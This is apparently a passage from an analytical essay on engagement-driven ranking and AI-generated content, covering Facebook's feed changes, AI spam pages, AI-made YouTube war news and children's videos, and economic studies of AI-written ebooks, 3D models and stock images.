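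Like watch time, this change penalized empty articles with tempting headlines, but it did little about false articles that people read to the end. In 2016 BuzzFeed News found at least 140 websites about American politics run from Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. Their young owners promoted invented stories on Facebook pages and earned money from Google ads on the sites. Several told reporters that they did not care who won the election and that stories favouring Donald Trump drew the most traffic. One teenager told Wired that he had earned nearly $16,000 in four months, when the average monthly wage in the country was $371.

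In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially comments and shares among friends and family. He cited research suggesting that people feel better when they use social media to talk to one another than when they passively read or watch. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

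In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents it had obtained about the change. Before the change, staff had worried that people were commenting and posting less. Under the new system, a like was worth 1 point, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. Divisive posts did well because arguments produce a lot of comments. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the system was rewarding BuzzFeed's most divisive material. A political party in Poland told Facebook that it had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent because of the change. Politicians have other reasons to post negative material, but Facebook's own researchers also warned of "unhealthy side effects". The company replied that political division had many causes and had begun long before.

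The change also failed to get rid of pages that depended on traffic. An internal Facebook report from October 2019, published by MIT Technology Review, found that "troll farms", many of them in Kosovo and Macedonia, were reaching 140 million Americans a month. Three-quarters of those people did not follow any of the pages. The operators mostly copied posts that had already been popular elsewhere, an easy way to score well on almost any engagement measure. The report does not show that they would have done worse under the old ranking, but strangers still had an enormous audience after a change that Facebook had presented as good for friends and family.

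### AI images and payment for engagement

Such operators also began posting AI-generated images. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 pages that had each posted at least 50 of these images. The median page had 71,000 followers. Some operators had stolen their pages, including one from a touring band. That page had about 9,400 followers before the new operator renamed it "Life Nature", and it then gained roughly 300,000 in a week.

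Many captions asked for a response. Pictures of people beside cakes or wood carvings had captions like "Made it with my own hands", as did a picture of Jesus as a crab, which got 209,000 engagements and over 4,000 comments. Facebook had chosen comments as a sign of human contact, but users often wrote them to congratulate the people in the pictures, not realizing that those people did not exist.

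Some of these pages had posted links with clickbait headlines. They switched to posting AI images with a link in the first comment. The link often led to a site full of advertisements and AI-generated articles. Meanwhile Facebook, competing with TikTok, was showing people more posts from pages they did not follow. Such posts rose from 8 percent of feed views in mid-2021 to 24 percent in the third quarter of 2023. In that quarter, an apparently AI-generated picture of a kitchen got 40 million views. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that ranking by predicted engagement spread these images, although they could not inspect the ranking.

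Facebook then began paying some pages bonuses based on the response to their posts, so those pages no longer needed the links. In 2024 the journalist Jason Koebler traced many of the images to people in India and South-East Asia who had learned the method from online tutorials. One maker reported earning $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves. In a November 2025 article in 404 Media's *AI Slop* archive, Koebler blamed platforms' payment programmes entirely for accounts abroad that posed as American partisans on X. That overstates their role, since the website owners in Veles did much the same for Google's advertising money. Bonuses make the work easier because a producer no longer needs a website.

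### AI-made war news and nursery rhymes

*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented events. One video from January 2026 falsely reported that the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv had been destroyed. The channels used AI for scripts, voices and pictures, and five also used AI newsreaders. A chatbot's suggestions for further edits had been left in the video descriptions. Several channels switched coverage together from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and later to Iran, which suggests that their owners were testing which conflict drew the most viewers.

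The channels had over 1.8 billion lifetime views, but one of them accounts for more than a billion. Some channels are much older than the network, which became active in the summer of 2025, and may have collected many of their views before they switched to AI. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the owners received any of the money. Twenty-three of the channels were still active on 23 March 2026.

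Children's videos have changed in a similar way. A New York Times investigation, republished in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), examined more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Many of the channels called themselves educational, although YouTube had listed false educational claims as a warning sign in 2021. When reporters sent YouTube five example channels, it stopped all five from earning advertising income and blocked them from YouTube Kids. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 organizations wrote to YouTube and Google about such videos in April.

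At a Brookings (2026) event in July, a speaker described online tutorials that present these videos as easy money. The tutorials' advice was, "Just make them at scale and something will trend."

Some makers defend their work. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI-animated songs full-time, told the Times that children's television has always relied on visual effects. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines who makes one or two kitten clips a day, calls the work creative and fun in a Michigan Public report (2025). Developmental psychologists told the Times that small children learn best from slow stories with a clear beginning, middle and end, which most of the short videos lack. But few studies have examined how short videos affect young children, so the psychologists are giving their expert judgement of the format rather than reporting measured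 harm.

### How much AI-made video do people see?

The most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing's staff opened a new YouTube account and counted the AI-generated videos among the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. They later did the same on TikTok for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which also covers videos with children's hashtags. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) made an independent count for the research group AI Forensics, using search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. The Times published a figure for one viewing session.

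| Source and date | What they counted | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | Top 30 TikTok search results for each of 13 hashtags | about 25% |
| Kapwing, October 2025 | First 500 Shorts on one new YouTube account | 21% |
| New York Times, early 2026 | Shorts in one 15-minute session, after a CoComelon children's video | over 40% |
| Kapwing, May 2026 | First 500 videos on one new TikTok account | 59% |
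| Kapwing, May 2026 | 2,000 TikTok videos with popular children's hashtags | 57% |

Kapwing concludes that TikTok shows new users three times as much "slop" as YouTube, but its two tests are not comparable. They took place seven months apart, and the TikTok count included low-quality compilations if the script and voice-over were clearly AI-generated. Each test also used only one account. The software adjusts to what the account has already watched, so the 500 videos in a test are not independent, and a second account might have produced a very different result.

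The Times checked videos by eye and with detection software, but its figure comes from only one of many sessions, and 15 minutes of short videos may be only a few dozen videos. Stanusch and colleagues avoided feeds because what appears there depends so much on each user's behaviour. Their hashtags included health, history and Donald Trump. That choice matters because Kapwing found far more AI-made videos about health and history than about fashion or music, where the share was under 2 percent. On Instagram, Stanusch and colleagues found only 13 AI-made posts among the top results.

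Nobody can work out what people see from the number of videos that exist. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, but many of these will never appear on a public platform. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, sample YouTube by trying random video addresses, and find that about two-thirds of all videos on the site have fewer than 150 views. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* covers a group of automated TikTok accounts whose 43,000 posts, mostly AI-made, drew 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 each. The researchers found these accounts through TikTok's feed, so they probably selected successful ones.

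AI-made videos therefore likely make up a large share of what new users, and children in particular, see on short-video feeds. The share for established users is unknown. Measuring it would require the platforms to publish the share of all viewing that goes to AI-made videos, as Deezer has done for music.

Estimates of what the makers earn are even less certain. Kapwing calculates that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, could make $4.25 million a year. That is about $2 for every 1,000 of its 2.07 billion views. Creators usually report a few cents per 1,000 views for Shorts. At 5 cents, the channel would have earned about $100,000 if most of its views were of Shorts. Even that would be a very good income in the middle-income countries where, according to a journalist cited by The Decoder, most makers of "slop" live.

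### When a better measure helps

Facebook's clearest success came when it stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking. In 2017 it had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. According to internal documents that the Washington Post described in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and were just as active as before.

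Giving heavy weight to comments had a different effect, because every producer then knew to aim for them. A comment on a friend's holiday photograph may well reflect a worthwhile exchange. A comment under a political post is more likely to be part of a quarrel, and one under an AI-generated picture of a cake may come from someone who thinks the cake is real. Facebook's system gave points for all three. The effect of YouTube's switch to watch time was somewhere in between. It made misleading thumbnails less profitable and overlong videos more profitable, which most viewers would probably consider an improvement.

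Companies also hesitate to adopt a better measure when it would reduce engagement. In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health that its software predicted people would reshare in long chains. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interactions.

Letting users say what they want has not solved the problem either. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested whether accounts could get TikTok to stop showing them a topic. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok puts the option where users are unlikely to look. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. TikTok's software treated a stated wish like any other recent behaviour, so the next few days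 of viewing could outweigh it.

Cheap production makes any improvement in ranking less effective. Suppose a hit earns $1,000 and one video in 100 becomes a hit. A producer who spends $5 on each video pays $500 per hit and makes a profit. If a better measure cuts the odds to one in 1,000, each hit costs $5,000 and the producer gives up. A producer who uses AI to make videos for 50 cents each would still pay $500 per hit, and so carries on, uploading ten times as many videos for the same number of hits. Withdrawing advertising income, as YouTube did with the five children's channels, would stop both producers if they had no other revenue, but YouTube first has to find their channels.

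## Variety: whether more works mean more good works

Cheap production lets producers gamble on many more works. According to the lottery model described earlier, audiences should benefit because some of the additional works will be unexpected hits. Economists first tested this idea on the music, films, television and books that digitization made possible, and in 2026 they began testing it on books written with AI.

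### The value of unexpected hits

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argue that customers gain more from unexpected hits than from online shops' extra shelf space, and they set out to measure how much those hits are worth. Extra shelf space is the benefit usually credited to online shops. A record shop has room for the popular albums, whereas an online shop can also stock thousands of obscure ones that each please a few people.

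The number of new music releases in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008. Aguiar and Waldfogel therefore asked what American listeners would have lost in 2011 if only a third of that year's new songs had come out. With perfect foresight, labels would have released the songs that sold best, and listeners would have lost only songs that hardly anyone bought. Real labels would have released the songs that looked most promising, so listeners would also have lost the surprise hits.

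A forecast of each song's appeal, based on facts available before release such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the label, explained about 32 percent of the variation in songs' actual appeal. Removing the two-thirds of new songs that sold worst would have reduced consumer surplus, the value people get from works beyond what they pay, by an estimated $0.51 million. Removing the two-thirds that had looked least promising before release would have reduced it by an estimated $10.09 million, almost 20 times as much.

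Even the larger sum is tiny in a market worth $7 billion, because listeners could still choose from over 2 million other songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the extra songs released since 1999 produced a benefit of about $43 million in 2011. The ratio of 20 also depends on how well labels can forecast. If the forecast explained 43 percent of the variation instead of 32, the ratio would drop to 7.6. Labels can listen to a song before they release it, and the statistical forecast doesn't include what they learn from that, so the true ratio is probably below 20.

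### Films, television and books after digitization

In 2022 Waldfogel repeated the comparison for three other media. The last column gives the gain from the additional works divided by what the gain would have been if producers had had perfect foresight.

| Medium | Variation in success that the forecast explained | Gain, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | 19.8 |
| Television | 11% | 12.9 |
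| Books | 22% | 8.6 |
| Films | 57% | 3.8 |

Film was the most predictable of the four, although Goldman's remark that nobody knows anything was about Hollywood. The figures for films, television and books are rougher than those for music because Waldfogel had to measure the success of films and series by the number of ratings they had on IMDb, and to estimate book sales from each title's rank on bestseller lists.

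These ratios concern how much extra works are worth if they come from much the same mix as the rest. In his 2017 article on digitization, Waldfogel also checked whether the number of good works rose. Americans made about 500 feature films in 1990 and nearly 3,000 in 2010. Fewer than 40 films from 1993 scored 87 or more out of 100 on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects critics' reviews, but since about 2000 the number has averaged around 80 a year. The number of acclaimed films therefore grew, but their share of all films fell. In television, both users' and critics' ratings of each year's 25 best new series rose sharply.

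The results for music were more mixed. After adjusting for the age of songs, Waldfogel found that radio stations played music released after 1999 more than music from the 1990s, and that people bought more of it. But an index based on critics' "best of" lists stayed flat, which suggests that the number of great albums did not change despite the growth in new music and the collapse in record sales after 1999.

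Waldfogel also looked at whether the successes came from producers the old gatekeepers would have turned away. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums rose from about 12 percent to 35 percent between 2000 and 2010, and independent films' share of cinema and DVD revenue rose from 20 percent to about 40 percent. About 75 percent of the most highly rated television shows from 2010 came from outside the traditional broadcast networks and HBO, compared with under 10 percent in 1970.

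The television figure is weak evidence that cheap entry leads to more good works, because a Netflix drama may have a bigger budget than a network show, and Netflix's own staff decide whether to make it. Self-published bestsellers are a better test because no publisher had to approve them. In comments to the American Economic Association, Waldfogel suggested two reasons why the golden age might not last: authors may have been releasing a backlog of books they had been unable to publish, and companies such as Netflix may have been overspending to win customers from one another.

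### When the added works are worse

Most of the songs and books that reached the market because of digitization had taken about as much work to make as the ones gatekeepers accepted, so there was no strong reason to expect them to be much worse. AI changes how people write books, so it may also change how good those books are likely to be.

Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate the problem with two imaginary sets of works. One has 200,000 works with an average quality of 0, and the other has 1,000,000 works with an average quality of −0.5. In both sets, quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many works in each set exceed a given level of quality.

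| Quality above | 200,000 works, average 0 | 1,000,000 works, average −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 308,500 |
| 1 | 31,700 | 66,800 |
| 2 | 4,550 | 6,210 |
| 3 | 270 | 233 |

The larger set has more good works but slightly fewer outstanding ones. The two sets are level at a quality of about 2.7. Roughly the best 700 works in the larger set are each slightly worse than the works of the same rank in the smaller set, and all the works below them are better. (A caption in the paper says that the 200th-best work is better in the larger set, but with these numbers it is slightly worse, at 3.04 against 3.09.)

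The number of outstanding works falls only because the larger set replaces the smaller one. If the original 200,000 works still came out and worse ones were added, the number could not fall. Readers of the best books would be worse off only if AI led good authors to write less, or less well.

The result also depends on how much the works vary. On their podcast, in *The Economics of Book Slop*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin wondered whether AI, by making books more alike, makes it easier to write a decent book but harder to write a great one. Suppose the million works in the example had half the spread, a standard deviation of 0.5. About 1,350 of them would exceed 1, compared with 31,700 in the smaller set, and probably none would exceed 2, so a machine that reliably produces middling books may not produce any great ones.

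### Ten million ebooks

Whether AI books resemble the million works in the table or their more uniform version is an empirical question. Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search pages to count the English-language ebooks released each month from 2020 to 2025, about ten million in all. They then drew a random sample of 331,360 titles from 30 categories. In April 2026 they recorded each book's sales rank, average star rating and number of ratings, and used the number of ratings as their main measure of quality. About half of the books had no ratings.

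For 48,193 of these books, they ran a 1,000-word preview through a detector made by Pangram Labs and counted the book as AI if the detector found any AI text in the preview. In practice, the detector classed about 95 percent of previews as either wholly human or wholly AI. They also collected all 479,650 books released in eight small genres since 2008 to follow individual authors.

Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 in the years before ChatGPT to over 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books grew most, with nine times as many in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022, while general fiction grew by only about 30 percent. The share of new books with detected AI was close to zero until the end of 2022, then reached 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and over 60 percent during 2025. Books without detected AI stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5 million a year from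 2022 to 2025, so books with detected AI account for most of the growth.

Average usage fell as releases increased, and it fell most in the categories that grew fastest. Reimers and Waldfogel projected that six years after release, a typical AI book would have 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. AI books also had worse sales ranks, and their star ratings were 0.2 lower on average.

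The researchers compared books of the same rank, such as the 500th most rated new title in a category and month, to find out whether readers nevertheless had more good books to choose from. Below the top 200, books of a given rank had more ratings where releases had grown faster, but the top 200 did not improve. With 30 categories and 12 months, the top 200 could include up to 72,000 titles a year, so someone who reads only popular new books would probably not have noticed any improvement.

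### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel next estimated how much consumer surplus AI books added. They modeled people as choosing between the year's new books and doing something else. For each year, they compared the surplus from all new books with the surplus from only those without detected AI.

The size of the gain depends mainly on two numbers. Let *a* be AI books' share of all use of the year's new books, and let *σ* be a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily readers swap one book for another. As long as new books take up only a small part of what people could be doing, the model's result is close to

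gain ≈ (1 ÷ (1 − *a*))^(1 − *σ*) − 1

If *σ* is 1, AI books only replace other books, and readers gain nothing. If *σ* is 0, AI books compete with other books no more than they compete with television or sleep, and the gain is largest. The researchers took *σ* to be 0.443, from their earlier work on books. The published gain of 7.2 percent for 2025 then implies that AI books received about 12 percent of the use:

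(1 ÷ 0.88)^0.557 − 1 ≈ 0.07

The same calculation gives the fourth column of this table.

| Year | New books (million) | AI share of new books | AI share of use (implied) | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 | 23% | about 1% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 | 34% | about 6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 | 53% | about 12% | 7.2% |

The gain is modest for such a large number of books, but it grew quickly. The gain for 2025 is 9.8 percent at *σ* = 0.25, where readers swap one book for another less readily than the researchers assumed, and 3.2 percent at *σ* = 0.75, where they swap more readily. Low prices also contributed, since AI books cost $7.94 on average and the others $16.46.

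An earlier version of the study, which the NBER summarized, attributes the gain in consumer surplus to the larger number of books. If authors had released as many books in 2023–2025 as in the three years before, but at the lower average quality, consumer surplus would have fallen by 13 percent. Instead, they released 6.7 million books, up from 3.6 million, and consumer surplus rose by about 5 percent.

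### Who writes the AI books

AI books may attract few readers because AI writes badly or because weaker authors use it more. In the eight genres, over 40 percent of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI, compared with about 10 percent of books by authors who had published before. The more successful authors in this second group had been, the less they used AI.

Reimers and Waldfogel separated the two explanations by comparing books by the same author. In 2023, AI books in these genres drew 89 percent fewer ratings than other books. When an author had written both kinds, the AI books drew 35 percent fewer. Differences between authors therefore explain most of the gap, although AI still seems to make a given author's books less appealing. AI may not cause all of the remaining difference, because authors may reserve AI for projects they care less about.

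By 2025 the overall gap had shrunk from 89 to 78 percent, partly because better authors had begun using AI. The gap between books by the same author shrank from 35 to 29 percent. The researchers suspect that the software improved, since authors with more experience of AI did not do significantly better with it. That is plausible, but in a sample of this size a six-point change could be chance.

AI books also came to vary more in success. In 2023 none reached the highest levels of usage, but by 2025 some did. This is evidence against the fear that AI can produce only middling books, at least as measured by usage. The newer models of 2026 came too late to be included in the study.

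### Objections to the estimate

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the number of ratings with estimated sales for earlier ebooks and found a reasonably good correlation of about 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match) seven months after release. But those books came out before ChatGPT, and readers of AI books may be more or less inclined to leave a rating. Producers can also buy fake ratings. The projection to six years adds more uncertainty, because a book from December 2025 had only four months of ratings. An AI travel guide that goes out of date quickly, for example, would earn fewer later ratings than the projection assumes.

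Detector errors are less of a concern for the general pattern. The detector found almost no AI in books from before 2023, so it seldom mistakes human writing for AI, and the AI share it found later closely matches the growth in releases. It could still miss much of the AI use, because it counts a book as human if AI wrote everything after the opening, or if the author planned it with a chatbot and then wrote it alone. If careful authors are the most likely to escape detection, the study understates AI's contribution. On the other hand, the calculation attributes to AI every book in which the detector found it, including books the author would have written anyway.

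A more serious weakness is that the model assumes readers know about every book on sale and don't have to search. Under that assumption, one more book can never make readers worse off, however bad it is, so the estimated gain was bound to be positive and the data determined only its size. The whole gain for 2025 would disappear if, without AI books to search through, people would have read about 7 percent more of the other new books than the model assumes. Usage of human-written books has stayed roughly constant since 2020, so there is no sign yet of so large an effect.

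Waldfogel had earlier argued that a larger supply need not make searching harder. A radio station with 100,000 listeners that plays a new song ten times uses a million listens to learn whether people like it. A streaming service can try the song on one listener at a time and may find out after far fewer listens. This works best for songs, since a listener can judge one in a minute or two, whereas a reader may not discover that a guidebook is bad until they visit a museum it recommends and find it has closed.

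The percentages also leave out older books. A reader in 2025 could choose from everything published before that year, so the gain relative to all available books must be smaller than 7 percent.

The study cannot show whether AI has produced better literature, because Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book. They acknowledge that commercial success differs from cultural importance. They think the lack of improvement in the top 200 suggests a limit to what AI can do for "elite cultural production". But the top 200 are the books with the most reader ratings, and a novel that critics admire may sell too few copies to be included. Only critics or prize juries could settle whether the literature is better, preferably without knowing how each book was written.

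### Few sales on CGTrader

Buyers seem less interested in AI-made works in some other markets. CGTrader is an online shop where designers sell 3D models for games, films and 3D printing. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) covers the year to May 2026. AI-made models accounted for 17.6 percent of uploads but only 1.1 percent of revenue, according to Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance*. CGTrader concludes that buyers won't pay for AI-made models because their quality is too low.

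Those two percentages exaggerate the failure. Fortune (2026) reports that CGTrader had begun accepting AI-made models only about a year earlier, so the comparison sets one year's uploads against sales from a catalogue dating from 2011. CGTrader says that supply grew by 18.5 percent over the year. If this means the number of models on sale, a catalogue of 100 models grew to 118.5, and about 3.3 of the new ones were AI-made. Because they arrived gradually, AI models averaged only about 1.5 percent of the catalogue during the year. They brought in 1.1 percent of revenue, so an AI model would have earned, on average, roughly three-quarters as much as the average model in the catalogue. A fair test would compare AI models with human-made models uploaded in the same months, as Reimers and Waldfogel did for books.

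The shop's survey of buyers is better evidence of dissatisfaction. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reports that 20 percent of buyers said AI models were not good enough, 7 percent used them only after heavy editing, and 5 percent said they worked well. People who print their models were even less impressed, perhaps because a badly made model can fail in the printer. But Mensley (2026) reports in *StAI Away* that 72 percent of buyers had not used an AI model at all. Some may be avoiding all AI models because they can't tell the good ones from the bad, a problem that economists call adverse selection.

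Buyers who are happy with AI output can make a model at home instead of paying for someone else's. Fabbaloo expects this to keep sales of AI-made models low. If so, low revenue would be a poor guide to how useful these models are, because the most satisfied users would make their own and buy nothing from the shop.

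## Crowding out: whether new works take income from existing creators

Readers can gain from new books even if existing authors lose. The estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus by about 7 percent in 2025 is therefore poor evidence about premise 4 of the argument from precedent, that the added works take attention and income from better ones. Several studies of ebooks, stock images and online art test parts of that premise more directly.

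### Four kinds of loss

People who complain that AI displaces creators may mean any of four things:

- **Fewer works:** existing creators publish less than they otherwise would.
- **Departures:** existing creators stop publishing.
- **Less income per work:** each book or picture earns less.
- **Less attention per work:** each one gets fewer readers, viewers or bookmarks.

Crowding out can mean that existing creators make fewer works or that they leave. Dilution means that each work receives less income or attention because the number of works grows faster than demand. Any of these losses can occur without the others. A novelist whose books each earn less may write more of them to compensate. An illustrator who distrusts a website may stop posting there but draw as much as before. A musician can lose most of an audience but little income if the paying fans stay.

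### AI text in self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for dilution among self-published genre fiction, including romances, thrillers and fantasy novels. They took a random sample of ebooks released on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026, excluding titles that hardly sold. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales records for 14,419 of them. They then ran each book's full text through Pangram's AI detector, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel had checked only 1,000-word previews. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text.

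The table shows how the novels did in pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale.

| AI text in the novel | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Novels with over 25 percent AI text sold, on average, about half as many copies as novels with none. Novels with a little AI text had a share of sales close to their share of titles.

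These averages cover more than three years, and AI books did better towards the end. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with over 25 percent AI text accounted for about 20 percent of sales in the sample, up from almost nothing in early 2023. Their share of all genre fiction sales must have been smaller, because the sample contains no novels published before 2023.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI changed this market through the number of books rather than their quality. In one example that fits this conclusion, a romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. But the most successful AI-using byline in the sample brought in $1.7 million within a year from only eight titles, and one AI novel sold 80,431 copies. If we judge quality by sales, those books were very good.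 Most authors who tried AI also did not publish faster. Of the 824 who had released a novel with over 25 percent AI text, 311 published more per month afterwards.

### Whether each novel earned less

In the study's sample, 19.2 times as many novels sold at least one copy in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but their total revenue was only 8.9 times as high. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by more than half. It would have fallen even if nothing in the market had changed, because the sample starts in January 2023, with both the catalogue and its sales near zero.

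Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter. Each novel earns $100 in its first quarter, $50 in its second and $10 in each quarter after that.

| | Novels on sale | Revenue in the quarter | Revenue per novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st quarter | 100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 13th quarter | 1,300 | $26,000 | $20 |

In this example, the number of novels grows 13-fold and revenue only 2.6-fold, even though each new novel earns exactly as much as earlier ones did. Average revenue per novel falls because the first quarter contains only new releases, while the thirteenth contains mostly old ones. The accumulation of old novels also explains part of the growth of the real catalogue, which reached 38.3 times its original size. A constant rate of publishing would have multiplied it by 13, so authors were releasing novels at roughly three times the initial rate, on average.

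Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem by counting only what each novel earned in pre-orders and its first 90 days. On this measure, revenue per selling novel rose in 2024 and then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight genre groups between 2023 and 2025. Low-earning AI books cannot have lowered those averages, because the averages exclude them.

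It is less certain that AI caused the fall. AI novels were already spreading in 2024, when revenue per book rose for novels with and without AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found that better authors had begun using AI by 2025, and each successful author who switched would have lowered the average for novels without AI text, even if no individual earned less.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general slump by pointing to fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre group where AI text arrived latest and is least common. Revenue per novel without AI text rose by 35 percent in that group. Dilution by AI would produce this pattern, but with only eight groups, a change in readers' tastes could easily explain one exception.

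The researchers also ranked the sampled novels in each genre. Where AI novels were rarest, novels without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places, compared with about 63 percent where AI novels were most common. This is a loss of position, but not necessarily of income. Because the number of places is fixed, a novel can slip down the list and still sell as many copies as before if total sales are growing.

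Novels without AI text had a smaller lead over novels with substantial AI text in genres where Kindle Unlimited was common, by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales and 8.4 points in share of revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that AI novels compete for the same loans when readers draw on a shared subscription. A subscriber also pays nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a disappointing AI novel wastes only time. The researchers do not treat the difference as an effect of Kindle Unlimited itself, because genres differ in many other ways.

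Kindle Unlimited also makes the revenue figures less reliable. The sales records do not separate subscribers' reading from ordinary purchases, and the researchers calculated revenue by multiplying every unit by the book's price. An author earns only about $1.50 when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel, whatever its price.

### Phrases shared with existing books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then measured how much of each successful novel consisted of rare phrases found in other books. They counted a phrase as rare if it had at least five words and appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. One example from an AI novel is "The question circled his mind like a vulture."

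Such phrases covered 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, and 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning novels with none. Among the 200 top-earning AI novels, those that earned more also had more of these phrases. The researchers found no clear link between earnings and these phrases in novels without AI text, although the difference between the two trends could be due to chance.

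In 200 novels that had won or been in the running for major literary prizes, rare phrases covered only 19.1 percent of the text. By this measure, self-published bestsellers without AI text resemble AI novels far more than they resemble prize-winning fiction, so most of the overlap seems to come from the genre. Shared phrases do not prove copying from any particular book, and some of the matching volumes may themselves contain AI text.

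### Existing authors published more

If AI books were driving authors out, we would expect existing authors to release fewer books. Reimers and Waldfogel tested this in eight small genres, including romantasy, world history and US travel. They grouped authors who first published between 2010 and 2022 by debut month, counted the books each group released, and adjusted for how output usually changes over a career. Output was stable from 2020 to mid-2023 and then rose above that level from 2024.

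This is good evidence against a large fall in the number of books by existing authors, but some of them may have quit. The researchers counted each group's total, which can rise if the remaining authors publish more. The total also includes books written with AI, which made up about a tenth of these authors' releases. And because AI reached every genre at about the same time, nobody knows how much existing authors would have published without it.

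Newcomers who write without AI may have fared worse. Across Amazon, the number of new books without detected AI has stayed roughly flat since 2022. If existing authors across the site published more, as they did in these eight genres, then either their extra books contained AI or new authors released fewer books without it. Some newcomers probably wrote their books with a chatbot instead.

Authors can publish more while earning less per book. Suppose an author used to publish two novels a year that earned $5,000 each, and now publishes three that earn $3,000 each. The author earns $9,000 a year instead of $10,000, for more work. If each novel earned $3,500 instead, the author would make $10,500, slightly more than before. Neither study measured authors' total income, so we cannot tell which case is more typical.

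Falling revenue is harder to reconcile with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that readers used the average human-written book about as much as before. Lower prices don't seem to explain the difference, because revenue in the sample of novels grew faster than the number of copies sold, so the average price of a copy rose by about a fifth. More likely, the two studies differ because they cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel's sample included nonfiction and traditionally published books, and self-published genre fiction may have done worse than these. They also projected reader ratings over six years instead of counting early sales.

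### Stock images

The best evidence of lost sales comes from *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), which studies a website that licenses stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. The site began accepting AI images in December 2022, provided that artists labelled them. For legal reasons, it continued to ban them from some markets, such as images connected with brand names. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market and compared changes in the markets that allowed AI images with changes in those that didn't. Prices stayed fixed throughout.

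*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that where the site allowed AI images, production rose by 136 percent and total sales by 82 percent. Production of images made without AI fell by 15 percent and their sales by 28 percent. The number of artists active without AI fell by 29 percent, though some may have switched to AI rather than leaving the site.

These percentages imply how many images and sales AI contributed. Take a market that would have had 100 new images and 100 sales if the ban had remained:

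| | Without AI images | With AI images: total | Made without AI | Made with AI (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 100 | 236 | 85 | 151 |
| Sales | 100 | 182 | 72 | 110 |

AI images made 110 sales, while other images lost 28. On these figures, about a quarter of AI images' sales replaced sales of images made without AI, and the rest were additional. The calculation is rough because it combines separate estimates. It would also overstate the losses if photographers moved their work into the markets that still banned AI.

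Artists who worked without AI nevertheless lost a lot of income. They receive a third of the net price of each licence, so a 28 percent fall in sales should mean a similar fall in their combined royalties. Sales and the number of active artists fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per remaining artist barely changed. The remaining artists probably still lost some sales, because the average should have risen if the weakest sellers were the ones who left.

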